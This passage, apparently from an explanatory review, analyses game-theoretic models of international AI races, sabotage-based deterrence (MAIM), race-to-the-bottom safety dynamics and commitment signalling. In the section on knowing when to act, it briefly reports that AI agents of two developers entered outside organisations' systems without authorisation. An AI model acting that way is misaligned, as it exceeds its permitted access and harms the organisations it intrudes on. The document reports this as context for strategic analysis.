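- If it did, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 per cent. The estimates are personal judgements, and the result would be 15 per cent if each were ten points lower and 39 per cent if each were ten points higher. Delaney also notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so the second estimate depends partly on the third.

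### Knowing when to act

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that rivals could observe each other well enough:

- The chips, computing power and data centres that spies can count may be a poor guide to progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors.
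- A breakthrough might come too quickly for a rival to detect it and respond.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, are working on advanced AI.
- Spying can itself cause a crisis, because the same access lets a state monitor a project or steal its secrets.

B might therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Suppose that 5 per cent of A's projects are dangerous, and that B's intelligence service flags 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. A flagged project is then only about 30 per cent likely to be dangerous. Suppose also that B loses 10 if it attacks a harmless project, 100 if it lets a dangerous one finish, and nothing if it stops a dangerous one. B should then attack whenever the chance of danger is above 9 per cent, which includes every flagged project. About seven in ten of its attacks would hit harmless projects.

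Arnold also warns of a spiral in which each side expects an attack once it looks close to superintelligence, and so wants to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting inspections, which would make mistakes less likely. *Refining MAIM* (2025), which David Abecassis wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that this is circular, because B needs inspections to know when to threaten A but has to threaten A to get them.

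B could get around this by treating a refusal of inspections as a reason for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar argument that a state which rejects transparency and protects its project against attack reveals its hostile intentions. But a developer with a harmless project may also refuse, because inspectors could steal its commercial secrets. A refusal is good evidence of danger only if developers with harmless projects usually agree to inspections.

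B may also misread what A's AI does. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own agents had entered outside organisations' systems without authorisation, so an intrusion from a rival's laboratory does not prove that anyone there intended it. If half of such intrusions were unintended, B could be certain where an attack came from and still be only 50 per cent sure it was deliberate. The imperfect-attribution model leaves out this uncertainty, which would also give a real saboteur a plausible excuse.

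### Where to draw the line

Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The first three concern the red line, the act that would trigger a response. The party being deterred must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, and the party deterring it must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems engineers the next generation on its own. Abecassis objects that this leaves B very little time to react. He also expects AI to take over research gradually, so no particular day would clearly mark the start of a recursion. Drawing the line at an earlier capability is also difficult, because a model that is better at programming in general will probably also be better at AI research, and developers can improve it further after its main training.

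A could exploit this by advancing in small steps, a tactic known as salami slicing. In the game with only an Unlimited response, a completed run raises A's payoff from 60 to 100 and lowers B's from 100 to 20. A Hard B gets 40 from a fight. If A divides its run into eight equal steps, B still has 50 after five of them and would rather accept that than fight. A has then raised its payoff to 85 without a response from B, even though B would have fought over the whole run.

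Salami slicing works less well if most of the danger comes at the end, as it would if a recursion produced a sudden jump in ability. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave B time to disrupt it.

They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be. No rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney adds that Russia is still deterred even though it does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down.

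The games support part of this reply. A holds back if it thinks a response is likely enough, even if it doesn't know exactly what would trigger one. But A must recognise roughly which acts are dangerous, and governments have much more experience with aircraft near a border than with training runs. Abecassis would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating computing power in data centres. That line would be easier to monitor but would also delay some benefits of advanced AI.

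### Whether sabotage would be enough

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a state, because the state would lose essentially the same thing by stopping its project as it would if a rival wrecked it.

This is an objection to the threat's capability. If a wrecked project leaves A with the 60 it would have had by staying out, A loses nothing by trying. If A also loses an investment worth 10, it is left with 50, and by the earlier threshold formula it stays out only if sabotage is more than 80 per cent likely to succeed.

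Abecassis doubts that sabotage would be so reliable. Developers watch training closely, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier copy of the model. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress more slowly.

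B could strengthen its threat by also threatening things unrelated to the project. If punishment lowered A's payoff after a failed attempt from 50 to 20, a 50 per cent chance of a successful response would be enough to deter A. MIRI therefore expects MAIM to shift from deterrence by denial, which makes a project likely to fail, towards deterrence by punishment, which makes A regret having tried. Strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to cause escalation.

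Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage. Frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is weak, and Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Even if A carried on, protecting its project would take money and time away from research.

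A delay might also be all that B needs. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was about six months behind the United States. A six-month delay would remove such a lead, even if the American project later recovered completely. But if each country delayed the other by six months, the United States would still be six months ahead. B therefore gains from sabotage only if it can delay A more than A delays it, or if it can use the extra time to negotiate. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would also be willing to limit its own AI development in return for an American slowdown.

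### Retaliation and nuclear war

The target of a sabotage threat can make threats of its own. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 review of American nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war. The United States could increase their fear of nuclear war by promising massive retaliation against sabotage, though Wildeford and Delaney consider this risky.

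Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on stopping a project before it becomes dangerous. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the risk of sabotage can deter A even if A does not know who would sabotage its project.

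That reply explains why B does not need a secure force for striking back after an attack, but it does not address the possibility that A's retaliation would deter B. In the two-level game with known preferences, B's Limited response works against a Hard A only if B is also Hard at the upper level. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so its case shows little about what B would do to a nuclear power.

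Secrecy could protect B from retaliation, but it could also keep A from recognising the sabotage as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja want early attacks to communicate growing alarm and a willingness to go further. A would learn neither if it mistook covert sabotage for a software fault, and if it did recognise the message, it might also work out that B sent it.

If milder attacks failed, B would have to decide whether to destroy A's data centres. Mazarr, who contributed to the RAND commentary, later summarised its case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise a few very large data centres, which suggests that B would need to hit far fewer targets. The number depends on whether A could continue its project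 at smaller sites.

The worse B expects to fare if A succeeds, the more risk of nuclear war it would accept. Suppose B gets 80 if A backs down and −900 from a nuclear war, and that A will back down unless there is a war. If A's success is worth 20 to B, B should accept a risk of war of up to about 6 per cent. If B instead expects A's success to lead to its subjugation, which it values at −400, it should accept a risk of up to 49 per cent.

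For this reason, the disagreement about how superintelligence would arrive matters. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, advance unevenly across fields, and take years to produce benefits. No single advance would then give one state complete dominance, so its rivals would have less reason to risk a war. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments cannot base their security on that expectation, because AI companies are themselves planning for a recursion.

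According to a commentary from LawAI, the winner of the AI race will not be able to rule the world unless advanced AI undermines nuclear deterrence, in which case countries will take large risks to preserve their ability to threaten a nuclear strike. Delaney argues that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every weapon in a nuclear arsenal and that dozens of warheads might survive, which is a reason to expect deterrence to hold.

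Hendrycks and Khoja accept that escalation is a danger, but attribute it to the race rather than to MAIM, and argue that a ladder of responses would at least give both sides chances to stop. This is a fair answer if states would attack each other's projects anyway, but if they would otherwise hold back, encouraging them to prepare for sabotage adds a danger. Rehman and colleagues feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, ready to attack on ambiguous evidence.

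### More than two states

Most of this debate is about the United States and China, but other states would have reasons to interfere. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it has less chance of competing. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI programme might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

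Each additional state that watches A's project raises the chance that at least one will misread it. If three states each have an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one will. Agreed inspections that gave all three the same evidence could bring the risk back to 10 per cent, but an error would then mislead all three.

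A successful attack may also help a third party. If B delays A by six months and C was three months behind A, C takes the lead. B then has to sabotage C too, or reach an agreement that covers all three. A may suspect C of the attack, since C gained from it.

### Resilience as an alternative

Mazarr would replace mutual threats with what he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Because they distrust each other, the United States would also improve its intelligence about foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and disperse, hide and defend its infrastructure to make it hard to destroy.

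*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks.) Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, so that it could avoid disaster however AI developed. The strategy does not aim to win the AI race or slow it down.

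Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more open to deterrence. They count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing, particularly if a state cannot credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. They prefer international cooperation to a race, but think carefully designed deterrence might also help.

Under MAIM, A's data centres must remain vulnerable, because B could not otherwise threaten A's project. This is nearly the opposite of the resilience Mazarr wants, in which both countries could survive an attack and retaliate, as the nuclear powers could during the Cold War, so that neither would gain by striking first. But B may be unable to tell whether A is protecting its computers against attack or preparing a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat such protection as evidence of hostile intent if the state also refused transparency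 and negotiation.

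## Models of AI races in which threats may fail to deter

The sabotage regime that Hendrycks and colleagues propose depends on a state being able to respond when a rival bids for dominance. Many formal models of AI races leave out this response. In these models, A and B are both Challengers pursuing the same technology, and only the danger of the technology itself might hold them back.

### Cutting corners to finish first

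An early model of an AI race is *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), in which each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes it as a study of how research ability, enmity between teams and uncertainty affect the likelihood of a disaster.

A simpler race with invented rules shows why the number of teams might matter. Each of n teams chooses the probability k that its AI will cause a disaster if it finishes first. Its chance of finishing first is its own k divided by the sum of everyone's. A winner with a safe AI gets 1, and everyone else gets nothing. If the other teams all choose h, a team that chooses k expects

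k(1 − k) / (k + (n − 1)h)

Maximising this and setting h equal to k gives the equilibrium risk, k = (n − 1)/(2n − 1). A lone team takes no risk. Two teams accept a 33 per cent chance of disaster, five accept 44 per cent and ten accept 47 per cent, so adding a second team raises the risk far more than adding a tenth.

Enmity also has a large effect on the risk. If the losers minded losing less, and so got half as much as a safe winner, the risk with two teams would fall from 33 to 20 per cent. If they got as much as the winner, nobody would take any risk.

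Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, credit Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman with showing that teams that know too much about a rival's progress may skimp on safety. Suppose teams A and B can each skip their safety tests, which gives a winning AI a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A safe win is worth 100 and any other result is worth nothing. If the teams are level, one that skips alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 90 per cent, and so its expected payoff from 50 to 72. A team that is far ahead wins anyway, so skipping lowers its expected payoff from 100 to 80.

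If the teams are level only 20 per cent of the time and neither knows who is ahead, neither team skips. Skipping would raise a team's overall chance of winning from 50 to 58 per cent, but the risk of disaster would cut its expected payoff to about 46. If they knew their positions, both would skip whenever they were level, and the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 4 per cent.

The effect reverses if the teams are level half the time. Without information, both teams then always skip safety measures, and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If they have information, they skip them only when they are level, and the chance falls to 10 per cent. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied this kind of private information in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, developers are unsure of each other's capabilities when they invest in safety.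 Abraham and colleagues list that work among studies of how to promote cooperation in races.

### Disaster that strikes those who wait

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous danger may fail to slow a race. In the model, two players with no private information can each deploy an AGI worth V at a cost of I. The first to deploy gets all of V. The AGI is safe with probability π, and otherwise it causes a disaster in which each player loses D, no matter who deployed it.

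Deploying is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I. A player that waits gets no prize but still faces the disaster if its rival deploys, so waiting is worth −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same on both sides and cancels, so a player deploys if

V > I / π

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where π is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy. A state that waits is assumed to survive, so waiting is worth nothing instead of −(1 − π)D. The state strikes only if

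V > [I + (1 − π)D] / π

The next table gives both thresholds when π is 0.8 and I is 8.

| Cost of disaster to each player | Prize needed to deploy AGI | Prize needed to strike first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 260 |

If the prize is 20 and a disaster would cost 100, deploying is worth −12 and waiting is worth −20. A player therefore deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With these figures, it runs from 10 to 35, and it widens as the disaster gets worse. (The paper's proof of this subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but the conclusion is right.)

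A nuclear war can also be a shared disaster. The two thresholds differ because of what each player expects to happen if it waits. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as a given in the AI race, while in the standoff a player that waits is safe. If q is the probability that the rival will deploy when a player waits, the general condition for deploying is

V > [I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D] / π

The race corresponds to q = 1 and the nuclear formula to q = 0. If q is 0.9, the threshold is 12.5 when the loss from a disaster is 100, and 35 when the loss is 1,000. Even a 10 per cent chance that the rival will hold back therefore makes the threshold depend on the size of the disaster again. This weakens Tan's conclusion that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that alarmed everyone, would not slow the race by itself, because it would do so if each side thought the other might stop.

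Greater danger can even speed up the race if each developer thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose A believes its own AI would be safe with probability 0.8 and B's with probability 0.7, and that B will deploy if A waits. At a disaster cost of 50, A's threshold falls from 10 to 3.75, because deploying first also protects A from B's AI. By the same reasoning, a developer that thinks its rival is more careful has an extra reason to wait.

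### Adding a threat of sabotage

Tan's main remedies are to share the prize and to penalize whoever deploys an unsafe AI. For instance, a developer might have to put down a deposit that it loses if it deploys without a safety certificate. This penalty falls only on the developer that deploys, so it does not cancel out.

Sabotage could impose a similar cost. Suppose A's attempt to deploy first fails with probability a because B sabotages it, and that this costs A a further K. B then deploys its own AI, which is equally risky. A goes ahead if

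V > (I + aK) / [(1 − a)π]

With the figures above, a 50 per cent chance of successful sabotage raises A's threshold from 10 to 20. If A also loses 40 from sabotage, the threshold rises to 70. A threat of sabotage can therefore deter a developer that is not deterred by the danger of its own AI. But the formula still does not include D, so the threat works no better when the AI is more dangerous.

The probability *a* depends on both B's willingness to attack and its ability to succeed. If sabotage would work 80 per cent of the time but A thinks B is 25 per cent likely to be Hard, *a* is 20 per cent and the threshold is 25 per cent.

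B's willingness to try to stop A depends on what B plans to do afterwards. Suppose the prize is worth 50. If B intends to deploy its own AI, an 80 per cent chance of stopping A is worth about 26 to B, however bad a disaster would be. If B instead wants nobody to deploy, stopping A removes the risk of disaster, so the same chance of success is worth 16 if a disaster would mean a loss of 100, and 160 if the loss would be 1,000. In this second case, a greater danger makes B more likely to be Hard, and A can also expect to be safe if it waits.

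This is a difficulty for the proposed sabotage regime, because the states expected to make the threats are also racing. A threat varies most with the danger when the state making it would also stop racing.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) includes sabotage among the policies available to the United States and China. In the one-shot version, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but sabotage is each state's best policy whatever the other does, so both choose it. The threat of sabotage therefore deters neither state, because cooperating would not prevent an attack.

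### When disaster costs more than losing

Abraham and colleagues ask whether the race has to begin, a question Tan sets aside. Two countries choose simultaneously between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country gets a payoff of A, and the other gets a payoff of B. If either country accelerates, both lose c. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates finishes first with probability x. Both countries know all of this.

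Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. The first country's expected payoffs are as follows.

| First country | Second keeps to the baseline | Second accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the baseline | 60 | 36 − c |
| Accelerates | 84 − c | 60 − c |

If c is below 24, each country accelerates whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off if neither accelerated. If c is above 24, there are two equilibria, one in which both accelerate and one in which neither does. The general condition for the second is

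c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The cost still cancels in the right-hand column, as it does in the suicide region. The two papers therefore agree about a country that is certain its rival will accelerate, but they differ on whether the rival can still choose.

When it is open and c is 40, a country should keep to the baseline only if it thinks the other is at least 60 per cent likely to do so. If c is 240, the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

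Roussel and colleagues consider unevenly matched states. Each can race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause to make its AI as safe as possible. When the cost of losing control is high enough, pausing is best for both. In another range of costs, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and would probably win anyway, while the laggard races because this is its only chance to overtake. Mutual trust would not help in that case, since the laggard would race even if it knew the leader would pause.

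The paper argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible, citing opinion polls and public statements by researchers as signs that people see AI as more dangerous. This is indirect evidence at best, because the model depends on how governments weigh a catastrophe against losing the race.

### Answering a race with a race

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, countries may hold back if they choose repeatedly and can respond to each other. Abraham and colleagues analyse a grim trigger strategy, in which both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently.

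Suppose c is 10 and earlier AI systems earn nothing. Holding back is worth 60. A country that accelerates alone gets 74 if AGI arrives in that round, and otherwise faces a full race worth 50. If AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in each round, accelerating is worth about 55, so the threat deters it. At 50 per cent, accelerating is worth 62 and the threat fails. The threat stops working once the chance exceeds about 42 per cent.

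The model keeps this chance constant. If both countries knew that it would exceed 42 per cent in some later round, they would both accelerate in that round whatever had happened before. Cooperation would then fail in the round before it, and so on back to the first, as deterrence did in the chain-store paradox.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously. A safety threshold, which might represent progress in alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the firms' top speed. If the more capable firm's technology is above the threshold, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

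Let λ be the risk of disaster per unit of time above the threshold, which is treated here as constant. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the results for strategies that depend only on the current state of the race are:

| Risk of disaster | General condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | λ < (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting restraint is not |
| 0.5 to 1 | Between the two cutoffs | Racing and restraint are both equilibria |
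| Above 1 | λ > (1 − g)α | Restraint is an equilibrium, and unconditional racing is not |

Restraint here means that firms at the threshold advance only as fast as the threshold does. If safety research were faster (g = 0.9), the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

A grim trigger can also sustain restraint in the middle range, where the threat to race is both capable and credible. It is capable above the lower cutoff, because a full race would leave a firm worse off than restraint, and credible below the upper cutoff, because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Above the upper cutoff the threat is no longer credible, but the firms don't need it because the danger alone is enough reason to slow down.

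The threat is weaker if a firm can develop a model privately before releasing it, because the firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. With the figures above and λ at 0.9, the threat can sustain restraint only if the period of private development is at most about 0.6 units of time. When λ is 0.6 and disaster is less likely, the limit is about 0.09 units. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten this period.

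### A rival that may never stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds private information about whether a rival can be persuaded to stop. In the model, each of two firms advances at full speed until it stops for good. The danger depends on the more advanced firm, so one firm stopping does not remove the danger.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that they are both rational, competition still leads them to develop the technology further than they otherwise would, but only up to a limit. In one of the paper's examples, two firms that always share the market equally stop at a technology level of about 1.0. If their shares depend on who is ahead, they stop somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5. At 3.5, the risk of disaster per unit of time is 0.8 instead of 0.3.

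The argument for this limit works backwards from what a firm would do if left on its own there. That firm would stop, so the other firm can safely stop first. The same argument applies to any number of firms, which suggests that adding competitors need not make the race endless if every firm can see what the others do.

They then suppose that each firm might be a type that never stops, and that seeing a rival stop takes time. The next table uses one set of their parameters, with time measured in years. In it, racing leads to disaster after a year on average, and each firm is about 8 per cent likely to be rational.

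| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| 4 years | Rational firms both stop at once, or both race until disaster |
| 1 year | Both race until disaster |
| 6 months | Racing until disaster is no longer an equilibrium |

Such a low level of trust can be enough because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever. At first, faster news makes things worse, because a firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped instead of stopping at an agreed time. If both wait, neither stops. Once news travels fast enough, a firm does better by stopping first, since a rational rival will soon follow.

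With more rivals, trust becomes harder, because a single holdout is enough to keep the danger growing.

### Which models contain a threat

| Model | Private information | Possible response to a rival that races |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Teams' capabilities, in some versions | None |
| Emery-Xu, Park and Trager | Developers' capabilities | None |
| Tan | None | None, except to deploy first |
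| Roussel and colleagues | None | None |
| Root, one-shot version | Not part of the basic dilemma | None, because both states sabotage regardless |
| Abraham and colleagues, repeated version | None | Accelerate for good |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Unreleased progress, in one version | Race for good |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Whether a rival would ever stop | Keep racing until the rival stops |

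The last three models contain a real threat, but only a threat to race. Carrying it out exposes both sides to the same disaster, and it cannot stop a rival that is about to finish. These models also leave out the choice between Limited and Unlimited responses and the target's decision whether to retaliate, both of which a developer that sabotaged its rival would face.

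## Revealing intentions through signals, disclosure and commitments

A Hard player could often get its way without a fight if the other side knew its type. But it cannot convince the other side just by announcing its type, because players have incentives to misrepresent what they know, as the political scientist James Fearon pointed out.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

A claim is more convincing if a Soft player would not want to imitate it. Fearon distinguished two ways to achieve this. A player sinks a cost when it gives up something now that it cannot recover. It ties its hands when it arranges a loss that it will suffer later only if it breaks its word.

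Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, gives a numerical example of both that also fits the two developers. A starts the run, and B gives way or attacks. If B attacks, A backs down or fights. A gets 0 from the status quo, 10 if B gives way and −10 if A backs down. A fight is worth −1 to a Hard A and −12 to a Soft one. Everyone knows that B is Soft, and B gives way if it thinks A is more than 80 per cent likely to be Hard.

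Suppose A must prepare before the run, and preparing costs 5 if A is Hard and 11 if it is Soft, perhaps because a Hard A already has spare data centres. A Soft A would now lose by starting even if B gave way, because its payoff would be 10 − 11 = −1. Only a Hard A starts, so B gives way and nobody fights.

A smaller cost also helps. If the preparations cost a Soft A only 7, it bluffs as often as it would if they were free. But B attacks 15 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent, because a smaller risk of attack is enough to make a Soft A hesitate. The chance of a fight also falls by 70 per cent.

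A can change what it will do once B attacks by tying its hands, but not by sinking a cost, because it will already have incurred that cost whether or not it fights. Suppose A publicly vows to fight, and breaking the vow would lower its payoff from backing down to −16. Even a Soft A would then rather fight. B gets −10 by giving way and at most −12 from a fight, whatever A's type, so it gives way without having learned which type A is.

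Vows are riskier if B's type is also private. Suppose B has a one-in-three chance of being Hard, in which case it will resist and leave a Soft A with −15. Vowing and starting the run is still worth about 1.7 to a Soft A, more than the status quo, so it goes ahead and one time in three ends up in a fight it would have preferred to avoid. Two Soft developers that both make vows can lock themselves into a fight.

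Some preparations combine both methods. A state that mobilises its army spends money it cannot recover, but it also improves its chances in a war and worsens its opponent's. Slantchev shows that mobilising can make even a tough Defender give way, which a vow alone cannot do.

### Signalling restraint

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, turn the usual signalling game around. A state that is ahead in AI may want to look harmless, because its rivals might attack if they expect it to use its lead to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest have the United States in mind, though they doubt that AI would necessarily give it such overwhelming power. Their game has three steps:

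1. A, the leading state, knows whether it is restrained or aggressive and chooses a signal of size m.
2. B sees the signal and either attacks, which costs each side c, or waits.
3. If B waits, A gains overwhelming power and decides whether to use it against B.

If A leaves B alone, both get 0. If A uses its power, B loses V<sub>B</sub>, which is more than c. An aggressive A gains V<sub>D</sub> and a restrained A gains nothing.

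Suppose A ties its hands, so that it loses m only if it uses its power against B. If m is at least V<sub>D</sub>, even an aggressive A would leave B alone. Both types can then send the signal, and B has no reason to attack either type.

For the signal to separate the types, an aggressive A must prefer being attacked to imitating a restrained one. With these payoffs it never does, because it can imitate the signal and get at least 0. Patell and Guest therefore add a loss, r, that an aggressive A expects if it leaves its advantage unused, perhaps because B might catch up. The signal can then separate the types if

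V<sub>D</sub> ≤ m − c and c ≤ r

If V<sub>D</sub> is 100 and each side loses 20 in an attack, the penalty must be at least 120, and an aggressive A must expect to lose at least 20 by holding back. Separation benefits only a restrained A, since an aggressive A sends no signal and is attacked.

Sunk costs cannot separate restrained from aggressive types in this model. With the same figures, a restrained A would give up as much as 20 to avoid an attack, while an aggressive A would give up as much as 120, because it would also gain the chance to use its power. In Slantchev's example, the type that wanted B to recognise it lost less by signalling. Here both types lose the same amount, and the aggressive type has more to gain. A sunk cost might still work if it hurt an aggressive A much more than a restrained one, as scrapping purely offensive weapons could.

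### What could bind a dominant state

A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and more powerful. A state's intentions can also change with its leaders. Patell and Guest calculate that if a restrained A might turn aggressive with probability p, B should wait only if p ≤ c/V<sub>B</sub>, where c is B's loss from attacking and V<sub>B</sub> is its loss if A dominates. If those losses are 20 and 200, the limit is 10 per cent.

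They apply this to the equilibrium in which both types tie their hands, but in that equilibrium a penalty of at least V<sub>D</sub> would restrain A even if it had turned aggressive. A change of leaders is therefore most dangerous when the penalty is too small or the gains from domination turn out larger than expected.

B may also doubt that A will ever gain such power. If B puts the chance at one in four, it should wait as long as A is no more than 40 per cent likely to abuse it. Patell and Guest think this kind of uncertainty makes restraint more practical, because the United States would not have to convince its rivals completely. They examine a range of possible signals, including these:

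| Signal | How it might restrain A | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises | Breaking them would damage A's reputation | Voters may not care about promises to an adversary, and a dominant state may not need a good reputation |
| AI systems trained to respect other states' sovereignty | They would refuse to help with an attack | Developers cannot yet make refusals reliable |
| More congressional control over the use of force | More people could object to a first strike | A short attack without soldiers, or a covert one, might escape the rules |
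| AI chips kept in a country A does not control | The host could seize or destroy them | A might take them back by force or no longer need them |
| Weapons that fire only after an enemy attack | A could not use them to strike first | Either side might deceive the sensors, and A may have other weapons |
| Automatic loss of key assets after a first strike | Punishment would not depend on anyone's decision | A rival might fake the evidence of a strike |

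Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures, but they consider the last three speculative and far outside current policy. B would also need to verify that A's known AI systems obey the limits and that A has no secret systems. Some signals could cause alarm. For example, if the United States announced new rules for weapons designed by AI, its rivals might conclude that such weapons were close.

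### Agents that can inspect each other

AI agents may be able to reveal their intentions by showing each other their code, which states and companies cannot do. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one.

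*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends this idea to private information. It starts with a case in which two countries go to war even though a strong country could prove its strength. Country A offers to divide a territory with country B, which may be strong or weak. Normally, a strong B would let inspectors in, and A would take a refusal as a sign of weakness. But these inspectors would also learn which of two places is B's weak point, and A would launch a surprise attack if it knew this, though not if it had to guess. A strong B therefore keeps the inspectors out. If A thinks B is probably weak, it offers less than a strong B will accept, and they fight.

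DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each player submits a device that reads the other devices and reveals the player's information only to those whose devices will do the same and follow an agreed plan. It punishes anyone else without revealing anything to them. B could then disclose its strength to A if A's device ruled out the surprise attack and offered an acceptable division.

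DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that equilibria with such devices can achieve any feasible payoffs that leave each type at least as well off as it would be if the others did their best to punish it. These include efficient outcomes, in which no player could do better without another doing worse. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges covered only outcomes in which no player would gain by lying about its type. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop that condition because their devices disclose either the truth or nothing.

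Two programs that each simulate the other before deciding what to do might never finish. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore have each program disclose its private information and cooperate unconditionally with a small probability, ε, and otherwise simulate the others. A shared random signal makes all the programs stop simulating at the same point. A cheater can exploit the unconditional cooperation only slightly. If no player's payoff can exceed 100 and ε is 1 per cent, cheating raises a player's payoff by at most about 2.

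Disclosure also makes Fey and Ramsay's condition for a peaceful settlement easier to meet. Let w<sub>A</sub> and w<sub>B</sub> be the chances of winning that the strongest type of each player expects against an average opponent, and measure the costs of fighting, c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, as shares of the prize. A settlement that every type would accept exists if and only if

w<sub>A</sub> + w<sub>B</sub> − 1 ≤ c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>

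In the earlier example, these chances were 80 and 70 per cent, so the two costs had to add up to at least half the prize for a settlement to be possible. If both players disclosed their strength and agreed that A would win 60 per cent of the time, their chances would add up to 100 per cent, and any cost of fighting would leave room for a settlement.

The players would still have to agree on how strength affects the chance of winning. The Effective Altruism Foundation's version of Clifton's agenda suggests leaving that estimate to a trusted third party, but the players would first have to agree on one.

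### What real agents lack

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current AI system or human institution has the transparency and commitment abilities their theorem requires. An agent would have to prove that the code it shared controls its behaviour, and share that code without revealing its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of the agents in a secure box, where the copies could read each other's code but report only what the agents had agreed to disclose.

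Neural networks make this harder because their commitments may be hard to find among millions of learned parameters. Agents trained separately by different developers might not be able to read each other's commitments at all. Rival developers would therefore have to coordinate on a design before their agents could cooperate in this way.

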